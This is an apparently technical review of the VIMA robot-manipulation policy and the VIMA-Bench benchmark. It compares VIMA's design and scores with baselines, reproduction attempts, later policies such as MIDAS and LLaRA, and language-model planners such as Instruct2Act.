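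## The original comparison of agent designs and attempts to reproduce it

Jiang and colleagues used VIMA-Data to train VIMA and three other kinds of policy that they adapted from well-known models. All four receive the same prompts and output pick-and-place and push actions, but they differ in how they turn camera images into network inputs and how they use the prompt to choose actions. VIMA beat the other three by a wide margin. Two other teams have since retrained VIMA. Their results support the main finding, but their scores on some tasks differ greatly from the published ones.

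### From prompt to action

VIMA is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are vectors that each stand for one piece of the input. Suppose the prompt is "Put the [red block] into the [green bowl]" and there is also a yellow block on the table. VIMA gets from there to an action in five steps:

1. Mask R-CNN, a standard object-detection network, finds the objects in the front and top images and draws a box around each. VIMA ignores its guesses about what the objects are.
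2. A small network encodes the position and size of each box, and a vision transformer encodes the cropped image inside it, resized to 32 by 32 pixels. VIMA combines the two into one object token. A typical step has three to eight of them.
3. The prompt's words become word tokens and its pictures become object tokens. A picture of a single object doesn't show where the object is on the table, so its token gets a dummy box. T5, a language model that Google trained on text, then processes the whole sequence and outputs a version of each token that reflects its context.
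4. The decoder, which is the part that controls the robot, takes the history so far (object tokens, the tool flag and past actions) and combines it with the encoded prompt.
5. Twelve output layers choose the action's twelve numbers, one each.

The fourth step relies on cross-attention. Each token in the history $\mathcal{H}$ produces a query vector, and each token in the encoded prompt $\mathcal{P}$ produces a key vector and a value vector. The decoder compares every query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

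$$\mathcal{H}' = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\mathcal{H}} K_{\mathcal{P}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\mathcal{P}}$$

Here $d$ is the embedding dimension (the number of entries in each vector), and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the query from the red block on the table scores 4 against the red block in the prompt, 1 against the word "put" and 0 against the green bowl. The weights are then about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so nearly all the information passed from the prompt to this token comes from the matching picture.

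The decoder alternates between cross-attention to the prompt and self-attention, in which each history token draws on earlier ones. The smallest VIMA performs this pair of steps once and the largest performs it 11 times, using the prompt each time.

The team trained only the last two layers of T5. It also chose a detector that rarely misses an object but sometimes reports one that isn't there. To get the policy used to such errors, the team added a false object to 5% of the observations during training.

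Jiang and colleagues report that, in early tests, choosing the twelve numbers independently worked as well as choosing them one after another, even though independent choices can cause mix-ups on task 5.

### The three rivals

Gato is a DeepMind model that plays video games, captions images and controls a robot arm. Flamingo, also from DeepMind, writes text in response to mixed text and images. Neither could run on VIMA-Bench unmodified, so Jiang and colleagues reimplemented the two models' main design ideas with VIMA's prompt encoder and output layers, and added a third design based on GPT. The resulting models, VIMA-Gato, VIMA-Flamingo and VIMA-GPT, use none of the original models' trained weights.

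| Design | What a token stands for | Image tokens per step | How the prompt enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA | One detected object | Typically 3–8 | Cross-attention |
| VIMA-Gato | One square patch of the image | 16 | Concatenation |
| VIMA-Flamingo | A learned summary of the patches | 4 | Cross-attention |
| VIMA-GPT | The whole image | 1 | Concatenation |

Concatenation means placing the prompt in front of the history and processing both as one long sequence, as GPT does with text.

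The agents compared with VIMA use fairly coarse images. Each view is 64 by 128 pixels, which VIMA-Gato divides into eight patches of 32 by 32. If the top view exactly fits the half-metre by one-metre table, each patch covers a 25-centimetre square, which can easily hold several objects. VIMA uses the same number of pixels for a single object. Any difference in performance could therefore come from the extra detail VIMA receives about each object, as well as from its use of objects instead of patches.

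### What the comparison found

Jiang and colleagues trained each design at seven sizes from 2 million to 200 million parameters, not counting T5's 111 million. These are the average success rates at the largest size:

| Design, 200M | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA | 81.5 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 48.6 |
| VIMA-Gato | 58.0 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 16.8 |
| VIMA-Flamingo | 47.4 | 46.0 | 40.7 | 12.1 |
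| VIMA-GPT | 46.9 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 12.1 |

VIMA leads VIMA-Gato by 23.5 points on L1 and by 32.7 on L3. Even with 2M parameters, VIMA beats the 200M-parameter version of every rival at every level.

VIMA does well on this benchmark even when it is tiny, which is a more accurate description than the paper's "strong model scalability". Its scores on L1 to L3 hardly depend on size. Making the network 100 times larger raises its L1 score from 76.5% to 81.5%. VIMA-Gato gains 20 points over the same range, though from a much lower start.

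The scores by task suggest that the weaker designs have trouble telling the target object from a distractor. In tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7, the robot mostly has to put the right object into the right container. On L3, the 200M VIMA-Flamingo scores 49%, 50%, 47.5% and 50% on these tasks, and VIMA-GPT's scores are just as close to 50%. Each of these tasks has one distractor on the table by default, according to Parekh and colleagues. A policy that could pick and place accurately but couldn't tell the target from the distractor would score about 50%. That looks like the best explanation, and it fits the coarse images, but episodes with several targets or second attempts would shift the expected score away from 50%.

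Jiang and colleagues' claim that VIMA is better at every model size refers to averages, and its rivals match or beat it on some tasks. In the sweeping task (task 12), all three rivals beat it at 2M, 9M, 20M and 43M parameters, by as much as 26 points. In the stacking task (task 11), VIMA-GPT beats it at 20M and ties with it at 200M.

### Less data

In a second experiment the team held the size at 92M and cut the number of demonstrations. These are the L1 scores:

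| Share of the data | Demonstrations per task | VIMA | VIMA-Gato | VIMA-Flamingo | VIMA-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1% | about 500 | 36.3 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | about 5,000 | 76.3 | 41.5 | 37.7 | 30.9 |
| 100% | about 50,000 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 52.3 | 52.8 |

VIMA trained on a tenth of the data beats every other design trained on all of it. Training VIMA on the full dataset adds only 3 points on L1 and about 9 on L3, so more demonstrations of the same kind would probably not help it much.

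VIMA has an advantage here because its object detector was already trained on 100 demonstrations per task, with every object labelled. That is twice as many demonstrations as the policy gets in the 0.1% condition. To compensate, Jiang and colleagues gave the other designs a vision transformer pretrained on other images, and trained it further on the same images the detector had used. This is a reasonable attempt at fairness, but the other designs still got no labels marking object boundaries.

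Pretraining the vision network also didn't always help the other designs. With 1% of the data, VIMA-GPT scored 17.0% on L1 with a vision network trained from scratch and 6.0% with a pretrained one. With all the data, VIMA-Gato scored 53.9% on L2 from scratch and 41.2% with pretraining. VIMA still scored higher in all these cases, but by less than in the main comparison.

### Where "2.9 times" comes from

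The paper's abstract states that VIMA beats the alternatives on L4 by "up to 2.9× task success rate". Most readers would take this to mean that VIMA's score is 2.9 times as high. The appendix shows a different calculation, which uses the 20M models:

$$\frac{48.8 - 12.3}{12.3} \approx 2.97$$

The figure of 2.9 is a relative gain, the gap between the two scores divided by the competing design's score, which Jiang and colleagues truncated to one decimal place. The ratio of the scores is $48.8 / 12.3 \approx 4.0$, so the wording understates the result.

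Using VIMA-Gato as the baseline, by contrast, increases VIMA's relative gain at 20M parameters. The appendix calls VIMA-Gato the best competing design, but VIMA-GPT scored higher on L4 at that size, with 14.2%, and the gain over it is 2.4. When VIMA is compared with the strongest competing design at each size, the largest gain is 2.8, at 43M, and the gain at 200M is 1.9.

The abstract's other headline claim, that VIMA is 2.7 times better even with a tenth of the data, has the same problem. The figure comes from comparing VIMA's 46.0% with VIMA-Gato's 12.2%, but VIMA-GPT scored 14.3% in the same experiment, which would make the gain 2.2 times.

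Relative gains also look large when the lower score is close to zero. The absolute gap on L4, about 32 points at 200M parameters, is easier to interpret and is still impressive.

### Object tokens or cross-attention?

VIMA differs from VIMA-Gato in both its image tokens and its use of the prompt, so the main comparison can't show which difference matters. Jiang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test the two differences separately.

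In one experiment, the researchers changed only the image input of the 200M-parameter VIMA. All three inputs that skip object detection (patches, a summary of the patches, and one token per image) did worse than object tokens. So did a version that detected the objects but then compressed them into a fixed number of tokens. The policy therefore benefits from having a separate token for each object, not just from detecting the objects.

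In the other experiment, the team kept the object tokens and replaced cross-attention with concatenation. The two methods did about equally well in larger models, but cross-attention did better in small models and on L4. The team attributes this advantage to cross-attention keeping the decoder focused on the instruction.

Vector length may also explain the small-model result. For a given number of parameters, the paper's concatenation designs often have much shorter vectors than VIMA. At 2M parameters, VIMA's vectors have 256 numbers, compared with 64 for VIMA-Gato. If the concatenation version of VIMA also used the shorter vectors, it had far less room to represent each object, and cross-attention may have had little to do with the gap.

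Parekh and colleagues later trained all four combinations of the two choices:

| Image tokens | Prompt | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Cross-attention (VIMA) | 79.3 | 78.8 | 72.3 | 48.6 |
| Objects | Concatenation | 79.2 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| Patches | Cross-attention | 63.0 | 62.0 | 44.9 | 13.9 |
| Patches | Concatenation | 68.0 | 66.3 | 52.9 | 23.4 |

Policies with object tokens clearly outperform those with patches, whichever way the prompt enters. Cross-attention doesn't help the object-token policies, even on L4, and the patch policies do better without it. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* also reports little difference between a concatenation policy with object tokens, which scores 88.2% on L1 and 49.4% on L4, and its copy of VIMA, which scores 87.2% and 49.6%. Jiang and colleagues' claim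 that VIMA's performance depends on both object tokens and cross-attention now looks wrong for all but the smallest models.

The table also suggests that the original comparison understated how well image patches can perform. Parekh and colleagues' patch policy with concatenation is close in design to VIMA-Gato, yet it beats the published 200M VIMA-Gato by 10 points on L1 and about 7 on L3 and L4. The lead of object tokens over patches on L1 falls from 23.5 points in the original paper to 11.2. Even the smaller lead may overstate the advantage of object tokens, because the object policies received exact outlines from the simulator while the patch policies received only the image.

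The remaining lead varies widely by task. With cross-attention, the object policy beats the patch policy by 85 points on task 4 (matching a goal picture) and by 71 on task 17 (moving an object through containers and back), but loses by 46 on task 16 (finding an old neighbour). With concatenation, the patch policy also does much better on task 9, which requires inferring an angle from pictures (42.5% against 13.5%). Object tokens seem to work very well for identifying objects and where they belong, but less well for some of the other information in an image.

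The size of the language model made no clear difference. Jiang and colleagues tried T5 encoders with 30, 111 and 368 million parameters, which had L1 scores of 78.8%, 81.5% and 80.8% respectively. One would expect this from a benchmark with fixed sentences, where better language understanding is of little help.

### Four weak tasks

At 200M, VIMA fails 18.5% of L1 episodes, and four tasks account for 86% of those failures:

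- **Task 5**, rearranging objects and restoring them: 56.5%
- **Task 9**, twisting objects by an angle shown in pictures: 18.0%
- **Task 16**, finding an old neighbour: 76.5%
- **Task 17**, moving an object through containers and back: 43.0%

It averages 96% on the other nine tasks, which leaves very little room for improvement there, so the L1 average mostly measures how a policy does on these four. Results on these four also vary the most when training is repeated, with the exception of task 9.

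### How much a score can move by chance

Each score by task comes from 200 randomly generated episodes, so a second test of the same policy would give a slightly different number. If the true success rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ episodes, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

for a policy that succeeds half the time. About 95% of tests land within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, which here means 7 points either way. The margin shrinks towards the ends of the scale and is about 4 points at a true rate of 90%.

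The difference between two policies' scores reflects the uncertainty in both. If two equally good policies are each tested on 200 episodes and score near 50%, a gap of up to 10 points is normal. Averaging over 13 tasks cancels out most of this chance variation, so two L1 averages for VIMA should rarely differ by more than 1.6 points by chance alone.

But this is only the error from testing one trained network. Training also adds randomness, because a network starts from random values and sees the demonstrations in a random order. On task 17 at L3, VIMA's score rises and falls as model size increases. The 39-point drop between 92M and 200M is almost nine times the standard error of the difference. Model size is unlikely to explain this drop, since the score rose by more than 50 points between 20M and 43M.

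### Attempts to match the published scores

Parekh and colleagues began with the original team's released copy of VIMA, which should have been easy to reproduce because it was already trained. It scored 66.3%, 65.8%, 62.9% and 21.6% on levels L1 to L4, about 15 points below the published scores for the 200M-parameter model on L1 to L3 and 27 points below on L4. They spent several weeks trying to close the gap and consulted the original team, but did not succeed.

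They then trained the design themselves and got much closer, with 79.3%, 78.8%, 72.3% and 48.6%. *Mastering Robot Manipulation* reports 87.2%, 87.0%, 84.0% and 49.6% for its own copy of VIMA. That copy has 92M parameters, so its L1 score should be compared with the original 79.3% at that size, not the 81.5% at 200M. The table shows L1 scores for the tasks where the results differ most and for task 9.

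| VIMA policy | 5 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 17 | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 92M | 58.0 | 14.0 | 80.5 | 98.5 | 40.5 | 48.5 | 79.3 |
| Published, 200M | 56.5 | 18.0 | 77.0 | 97.0 | 76.5 | 43.0 | 81.5 |
| Released copy, tested again | 49.5 | 14.5 | 90.5 | 5.0 | 43.5 | 3.0 | 66.3 |
| Retrained by Parekh and colleagues | 8.5 | 19.0 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 79.3 |
| Retrained for *Mastering Robot Manipulation* | 65.0 | 13.5 | 96.0 | 100 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 87.2 |

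Parekh and colleagues' retrained policy has the same average score as the published 92M model, but this is partly a coincidence, because it scores about 50 points lower on task 5 and 25 higher on task 17.

Task 9 is the only task that is consistently weak across all five rows. Every version of VIMA scores between 13.5% and 19% on it, so the failure almost certainly comes from the design. Results on task 16 look more like luck, since the published scores at all seven sizes and the three later results fall into two separate groups, 39.5% to 49.5% and 76.5% to 88%.

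### Why the results differ

For the released copy, Parekh and colleagues suggest three possible causes: chance in the choice of episodes, a different checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's parameters) from the one in the paper, and their own misunderstandings when they rebuilt the test code.

Chance can't be the main cause of the lower scores. The original team didn't publish a fixed list of test episodes, so each group tests on different ones. The team also said on GitHub that it ran 100 episodes per task, although the scores suggest 200. But different episodes can't explain a drop from 97% to 5% on task 15, or a 15-point drop in the average over 13 tasks.

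The losses are also concentrated in a few tasks. Tasks 15, 16 and 17 account for more than 80% of the drop on L1, and success also collapsed on the held-out task 14, which closely resembles task 15. Parekh and colleagues write that success was significantly lower on every task except task 3, but their table shows higher L1 scores on tasks 11 and 12.

Task 15 wasn't broken in their version of the benchmark, because their retrained VIMA passed 96.5% of its episodes. The problem was therefore in the released checkpoint or in how they prepared its inputs. A network can depend on details that a paper never mentions, and a model trained from scratch in the new code would adapt to any that had changed, while the released checkpoint could not. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

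There are more possible explanations for the retrained policies' results. Jiang and colleagues released the demonstrations without saying which ones they had used for training and which for validation, so each group had to make its own split. This probably didn't matter much, because about 92% of the data goes into training either way and VIMA does nearly as well on L1 with a tenth of the data.

Exact object outlines are a more plausible explanation, because both later teams used them while the original VIMA relied on its detector. But they can't explain the gap between the two later teams on task 16, where Parekh and colleagues scored 49.5% and the copy in *Mastering Robot Manipulation* scored 88.0%. Exact boxes also made little difference in the original team's own test. Almost three quarters of the copy's 7.9-point lead over the published 92M model on L1 comes from tasks 16 and 17, which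 test memory more than the ability to find objects.

Parekh and colleagues also changed the training procedure. They lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) gradually over all ten passes through the data, because the original schedule had done worse in early trials. They divided each demonstration's loss by its length, which removes the extra weight that the original sum gives a seven-step demonstration over a one-step demonstration.

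The same trained network that scored 8.5% on task 5 passed 57% of the task's episodes when Parekh and colleagues reworded the prompt. It had evidently learned how to put objects back, but something about the original wording kept it from doing so. The new loss therefore doesn't seem to explain the low score, even though task 5 has some of the longest demonstrations.

Variation between training runs probably accounts for much of what remains. A swing of 50 points on one task moves the L1 average by 3.8 points, and two such swings in the same direction move it by almost 8, about the difference between 79.3% and 87.2%. *Mastering Robot Manipulation* contains two sets of scores for its concatenation policy. On L1, its task 5 score is 62.0% in one table and 75.5% in another, a larger gap than chance variation over 200 episodes would normally produce.

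This limits what a comparison of single runs can show. The lead of object tokens over patches is large enough to remain credible, and it appears in both papers that tested it. A lead of 3 or 4 points on L1 could come from a lucky result on one task. On L3, for example, Parekh and colleagues' concatenation policy beats their VIMA by 4.8 points, and task 17 accounts for 3.9 of those points.

Training the same design several times with different random seeds would measure this variation directly and wouldn't need much computing time. Each of Parekh and colleagues' runs took about ten hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, so five runs would take roughly two days. They also released their data splits, seeds, settings and a checkpoint from every pass through the data, which gives later teams a common starting point that the original release lacked.

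## Later policies trained on the same demonstrations

Most of VIMA's failures on L1 are in tasks 5, 9, 16 and 17, and later policies trained on the same demonstrations have improved mostly on those tasks. *Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* introduces MIDAS (Multi-modal Inverse Dynamics AgentS), which has the strongest results. MIDAS scores 97.8% on L1, 97.9% on L2 and 93.4% on L3, while the same team's retrained copy of VIMA scores 87.2%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Both policies have 92 million parameters, were trained on the full set of demonstrations and received the simulator's exact object outlines.

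MIDAS's 10.6-point lead on L1 comes entirely from those four tasks. Their scores rise by a combined 141 points, while the other nine tasks lose a combined 2.5.

### What MIDAS changed

MIDAS keeps VIMA's object tokens and its T5 language model, and joins the prompt to the history by concatenation. It then makes three changes.

It predicts the numbers of an action one after another. VIMA's independent choices can mix up two moves on task 5, where the robot may return either the heart or the cross first. MIDAS instead feeds each chosen number back into the network before it chooses the next:

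$$\pi(a_t \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{H}) = \prod_{n=1}^{6} \pi(a_t^n \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{H}, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^{n-1})$$

Suppose the heart lies at position 30 along the table and the cross at 70. The first number is still a coin toss. But once it comes out as 30, the heart's remaining numbers become far more likely than the cross's, so a well-trained network completes one consistent move nearly every time. (The product has six factors because the other six of the action's twelve numbers never vary in VIMA-Bench. Predicting all twelve gave almost the same scores.)

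One of the paper's test versions nearly isolates this change, because it adds only sequential prediction to the team's concatenation policy. On L1 it scores 84.5% on task 5, where the concatenation policy scored 62.0% in one table and 75.5% in another. On task 17 it scores 97.0%, up from about 80%. Its average doesn't improve, though, because its score on task 16 falls from 92.5% to 49.5%.

MIDAS's second change is a residual connection, which adds each picture's original token to T5's output for that token. This gives the rest of the network visual details that T5 tends to lose, such as an object's rotation.

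The third change is a round of pretraining on inverse dynamics, which means working out the action that leads from one scene to the next. Ordinary behavioural cloning gives little practice at this because the network never sees the scenes that follow the action it has to predict. The recordings do contain those scenes, so the method needs no new demonstrations. The team replaced each recording's prompt with "Follow this motion:" and then every scene in order. For a recording of a block going into a bowl, the new prompt shows the table before and after the move, and the correct answer is the oracle's original action. After 20 passes through the data in this form, MIDAS trains for another ten on the original prompts.

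### How pretraining solved task 9

Without pretraining, MIDAS scores 91.6%, 91.8% and 88.3% on L1, L2 and L3. Pretraining adds 6.2 points on L1, and 6.1 of those come from task 9, which rises from 20.5% to 100%. On L3, task 9 rises from 20.5% to 97.0%, while the other eleven tasks lose an average of 1.4 points each. Across the three levels, nearly all of the benefit from pretraining the full-size model is therefore on task 9.

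Task 9 defines "twist" with pictures of objects before and after a rotation, which closely resembles the pretraining task. But pretraining alone wasn't enough. The table shows L1 success on task 9 for three ways of encoding the prompt. VL-T5 is a version of T5 trained on both pictures and text.

| Prompt encoder | No pretraining | 31,000 steps | 52,000 steps | 103,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
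| T5 alone | 16.0 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| T5 with the direct path | 20.5 | 52.0 | 99.5 | 100 |
| VL-T5 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 21.0 | 100 |

T5 alone never scores above 22%, which supports the team's suspicion that the angle was getting lost in the language model. Intermediate scores are rare, since a policy either learns to read the angle or doesn't. With the direct path and full pretraining, the 20-million-parameter version scores 19.0% and the 43-million version scores 100%.

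Extra training time doesn't explain the gain. The team trained VIMA for as many steps as MIDAS gets in total, and its L1 average came out at 84.3%, lower than before. An alternative form of pretraining also failed. It let the network see future scenes while predicting hidden actions, but it didn't put those scenes in the prompt. Task 9 stayed at 17.5%, so the practice apparently has to involve reading a sequence of pictures from a prompt. (The same practice lifts MIDAS off zero on the held-out task 10, whose wording is almost identical.)

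The demonstrations therefore contained enough information to solve task 9, so VIMA's design and training method caused its failure there.

### Task 16 with unfamiliar objects

In task 16, the robot has to put one object into a container, then add the object that used to lie on a given side of the first. MIDAS succeeds in 94.0% of these episodes on L1 and 93.0% on L2, but only 47.0% on L3, where the objects are new.

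The paper doesn't explain this, but its tests rule out several possible causes. More data doesn't help. Without pretraining, the policy scores 53.5% with a tenth of the demonstrations, 57.5% with half and 50.5% with all of them. Larger networks do help on L1, where the versions without pretraining score below 50% up to 20 million parameters and above 92% from 43 million. But size doesn't help much on L3, where no size of MIDAS trained on all the demonstrations scores above 54%, and the retrained VIMA gets 58.5%. Object detection can't be the cause, since all of these policies had exact object outlines.

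MIDAS passes at least 94% of episodes on every other L3 task, so it can generally handle new objects. Task 16 differs because the prompt doesn't show or describe the second object. The policy has to choose it purely by where it lies relative to a position that is now empty. Perhaps the larger networks learned to do this in a way that depends on how the training objects look. A score near 50% would also fit a policy that always moves the first object correctly and then guesses between two candidates. Both explanations are conjecture, and counting which wrong objects the robot picked up would help a lot in testing them.

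### Starting from a pretrained vision-language model

MIDAS improves on VIMA's design, but Li, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *LLaRA*, started from LLaVA-1.5, a model with about 7 billion parameters that had already learned to answer questions about images. They rewrote the demonstrations as questions and answers. Each question contains the front camera's image, the task and a list of past actions. Each answer is a sentence that gives a pick point in image coordinates, such as (0.480, 0.367), an angle and a drop point.

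LLaVA was trained on one image at a time, so Li and colleagues replaced the prompt's pictures with text. A picture of a single object becomes a phrase such as "rainbow letter T", and in the better versions each object also gets a bounding box. This changes what L3 tests, because VIMA can match a new object to its picture, whereas LLaRA has to recognise it from a name and a location in another image.

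The team also generated six kinds of extra training tasks from the same recordings, such as finding an object or predicting what the table will look like after a move. These tasks helped most when demonstrations were scarce.

Trained on 80,000 demonstrations, about 12% of the total, LLaRA scores 90.0% on L1, 88.1% on L2 and 79.2% on L3. This version used true bounding boxes for the prompt's pictures but worked from the raw camera image of the table. Li and colleagues report that it beats VIMA at all three levels. Their 20 episodes per task are enough to support the 9.3-point lead on L1, but the lead on L3 is only 1.3 points, with a standard error of up to 3.7, so the two policies are tied at that level.

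They ran the largest VIMA model that Jiang and colleagues had released, with true boxes, and got 80.7%, 81.9% and 77.9%, very close to the published scores. Parekh and colleagues had got only 66.3% on L1 with a released copy. If both teams used the same file, the released model works, and the lower score was most likely due to how Parekh and colleagues prepared its inputs.

The table compares L1 scores by the amount of training data. VIMA's scores are the original ones at 92 million parameters.

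| Share of demonstrations | VIMA | MIDAS without pretraining | MIDAS | LLaRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 36.3 | – | – | 64.6 |
| 10–12% | 76.3 | 88.4 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| 50% | – | 88.6 | 97.1 | – |
| 100% | 79.3 | 91.6 | 97.8 | – |

LLaRA scores far higher than VIMA when both are trained on about 1% of the demonstrations, even though it has to locate the objects in the prompt's pictures itself, without true bounding boxes. With 10–12% of the demonstrations, it does about as well as MIDAS, which is less than a seventieth of its size but had exact object outlines and a second camera. So a pretrained vision-language model seems to help a lot with a few hundred demonstrations per task and much less with 5,000.

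Writing actions as ordinary text also matters most when data is scarce. Li and colleagues trained the same model to output actions as special codes, in the style of Google's RT-2 robot model. With 8,000 demonstrations and no extra exercises, this version scored 3.8% on L1, while the text version scored 57.3%. With all the demonstrations and the same boxes for prompt pictures, the special-code version scored 86.2% on L1 and matched LLaRA's 88.1% on L2.

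The list of past actions also helps LLaRA. At 8,000 demonstrations, removing it cut the L1 score from 57.3% to 45.8%. The model's input doesn't include earlier images of the table, so the list is its only record of where objects used to be.

*IVRA* (2026) gives an already trained LLaRA information about how parts of the image relate to each other, without further training. It reports better scores than LLaRA both with and without true boxes, again from 20 episodes per task.

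### Picturing the next step

*Generate Subgoal Images before Act* (Ni, Hao and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoTDiffusion, a system that uses an image generator to draw the table as it should look after the next step. A small second network compares that picture with the current scene and outputs the move, and the cycle repeats. Keeping track of progress is the hard part because an image generator can easily repeat or skip a step, so Ni and colleagues trained a separate module to work out how much of the prompt the latest picture has completed.

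They trained on 10,000 demonstrations per task, along with the correct intermediate scenes from the oracle, and tested three of the longer tasks:

| Task | VIMA, as trained by Ni and colleagues | CoTDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5, rearrange and restore | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| 17, move through containers and back | 38.2 | 51.7 |
| 12, sweep without exceeding a line | 67.2 | 83.1 |

CoTDiffusion consistently outperforms VIMA, but its absolute scores are low. With about half as many demonstrations per task, MIDAS without pretraining succeeds 74.0%, 93.0% and 93.0% of the time on the same three tasks at L1. MIDAS had exact outlines and also learned from ten other tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that drawing the next step isn't necessary for tasks this short. CoTDiffusion's advantage over VIMA is clearest with a single camera, where its average falls from 64.6% to 56.0% while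 VIMA's falls from 49.5% to 34.9%.

Ni and colleagues also report results on "L1" to "L3", but they define these levels differently from the benchmark. Their L3 adds further operations to a prompt, such as rotating an object after rearranging the table.

*PERIA*, a follow-up by much of the same team (Ni, Hao and colleagues), uses a language model to write an instruction for each step and an image generator to draw the result. It accepts VIMA-Bench's mixed prompts as well as less explicit requests, such as spelling the name of a computer science conference with letter blocks. Because this test is broader than L1 to L3, its averages are not directly comparable with averages from those levels.

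In *Interleave-VLA*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) adapted OpenVLA, an open robot policy that takes written instructions, to accept pictures within the instruction. The adapted version's average score on L1 to L3 is more than double the original's. Much of what a VIMA-Bench prompt conveys is in its pictures, so this gain is less impressive than it sounds. Fan and colleagues left VIMA out of the comparison because it depends on a separately trained detector. That is a fair way to compare policies that work from the whole image, but it removes the strongest competitor.

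### Where L1 to L3 are saturated

MIDAS and the retrained VIMA ran 200 episodes per task under the same conditions, so their results best show which tasks still have room for improvement. Each cell lists success on L1, L2 and L3.

| Task | Retrained VIMA | MIDAS |
|---|---|---|
| 1, put object in container | 100 / 100 / 99.5 | 98.5 / 98.5 / 98.0 |
| 2, find objects by texture | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 99.0 |
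| 3, rotate | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| 4, match a picture | 100 / 99.5 / 99.5 | 99.5 / 99.0 / 99.5 |
| 5, match and restore | 65.0 / 61.0 / 63.0 | 94.0 / 96.5 / 94.0 |
| 6, new adjective | 99.5 / 100 / 99.5 | 100 / 99.5 / 97.5 |
| 7, new nouns | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 99.0 |
| 9, twist | 13.5 / 12.5 / 12.0 | 100 / 100 / 97.0 |
| 11, stack in order | 96.0 / 97.5 / 98.5 | 100 / 100 / 96.5 |
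| 12, sweep | 94.5 / 95.0 / – | 94.0 / 95.5 / – |
| 15, same outline | 100 / 100 / 99.5 | 95.5 / 95.0 / 95.0 |
| 16, old neighbour | 88.0 / 87.5 / 58.5 | 94.0 / 93.0 / 47.0 |
| 17, containers and back | 77.0 / 77.5 / 78.0 | 96.5 / 96.0 / 98.0 |

VIMA had already saturated eight tasks (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 11 and 15), with every score at 96% or more. MIDAS also brings tasks 9 and 17 above 95%. Task 5 is borderline, but a version of MIDAS without the direct visual path reached 98.5% on L1, so the task is solvable too.

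Task 12 no longer separates policies, although none succeeds every time. MIDAS scores about 94% at full size, 95.5% with 4 million parameters and 93.5% with a tenth of the data. The demonstrations may be limiting these scores. Li and colleagues found that the dataset records the spatula's rotation as zero in every sweeping demonstration, which also led them to leave out L4. Some failures may also be unavoidable because pushing loose objects is less predictable than moving them by suction.

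That leaves task 16 on L3 as the only clearly unsolved case. It accounts for 4.4 of the 6.6 points MIDAS loses at that level. With a perfect score on task 16, MIDAS would average 97.8% on L3, the same as on L1.

Published comparisons don't always reflect how much scores have improved. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a planner and lists VIMA at 43.0% on task 17 and 18.0% on task 9. A method that beats those scores may not outperform the best policies trained on the demonstrations.

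A saturated task can still distinguish policies under harder conditions, such as training on much less data. MIDAS without pretraining still averages 98% on the eight easy tasks with a tenth of the demonstrations, so a useful test would need to cut them to about 1%, where LLaRA and VIMA are 28 points apart.

Shrinking the network also reveals differences, this time between L1 and L2. With 2 million parameters and no pretraining, MIDAS succeeds in 98.5% of task 2 trials on L1 but 84.5% on L2, and its success rate on task 7 drops from 100% to 91.0%. The small network seems to have partly memorised which textures go with which shapes. At 92 million parameters, MIDAS scores 100% on both tasks at both levels.

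Policies that get neither object outlines nor a detector have the most room to improve on the ordinary version of the benchmark. The best image-patch policy that Parekh and colleagues trained scored 68.0% on L1, almost 30 points below MIDAS.

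## Planners built on pretrained language and vision models

MIDAS, LLaRA and the other policies described so far all learned from VIMA-Data. Planners instead use a language or vision-language model trained on other data to plan the moves from the prompt, and the robot carries them out with the benchmark's ready-made pick-and-place and push actions. On the tasks that most planner papers share, the best planners score about as high as VIMA and well below MIDAS.

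### From prompt to program

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Act*, had a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, write a short Python program for each prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Put the [red block] into the [green bowl]" and a yellow block also lies on the table. Their system handles it like this:

1. It stores the prompt's two pictures under names and passes the language model only the sentence, with the names in place of the pictures.
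2. The language model also receives a list of functions it may call and five worked examples. It writes a program that calls the functions in a suitable order.
3. The program fetches the top camera image. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network from Meta, outlines everything that looks like an object.
4. CLIP, an OpenAI network that turns pictures and text into comparable vectors, encodes each outlined object and the prompt's picture of the red block. The program picks the closest match, then does the same for the bowl.
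5. A fixed formula converts the two outlines into positions on the table, and the program calls the pick-and-place movement with them.

If $F_I$ is the vector for the prompt's picture and $F_{I_i}$ the vector for the $i$-th object on the table, the fourth step chooses

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; \operatorname{sim}(F_I, F_{I_i}).$$

The similarities might be 0.93 for the red block, 0.88 for the yellow one and 0.61 for the bowl. The red block is the right choice, but its margin over the yellow block is small, and a shadow or a badly drawn outline could reverse their order.

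The language model receives no images of the table. It has to put the function calls in the right order, and some tasks that were hard for VIMA are easy to write as programs. In task 17 (containers and back), VIMA has to recover the object's starting position from its history, whereas a program can save that position in a variable before the first move. For task 5, the program restores the objects by swapping the start and end of each move.

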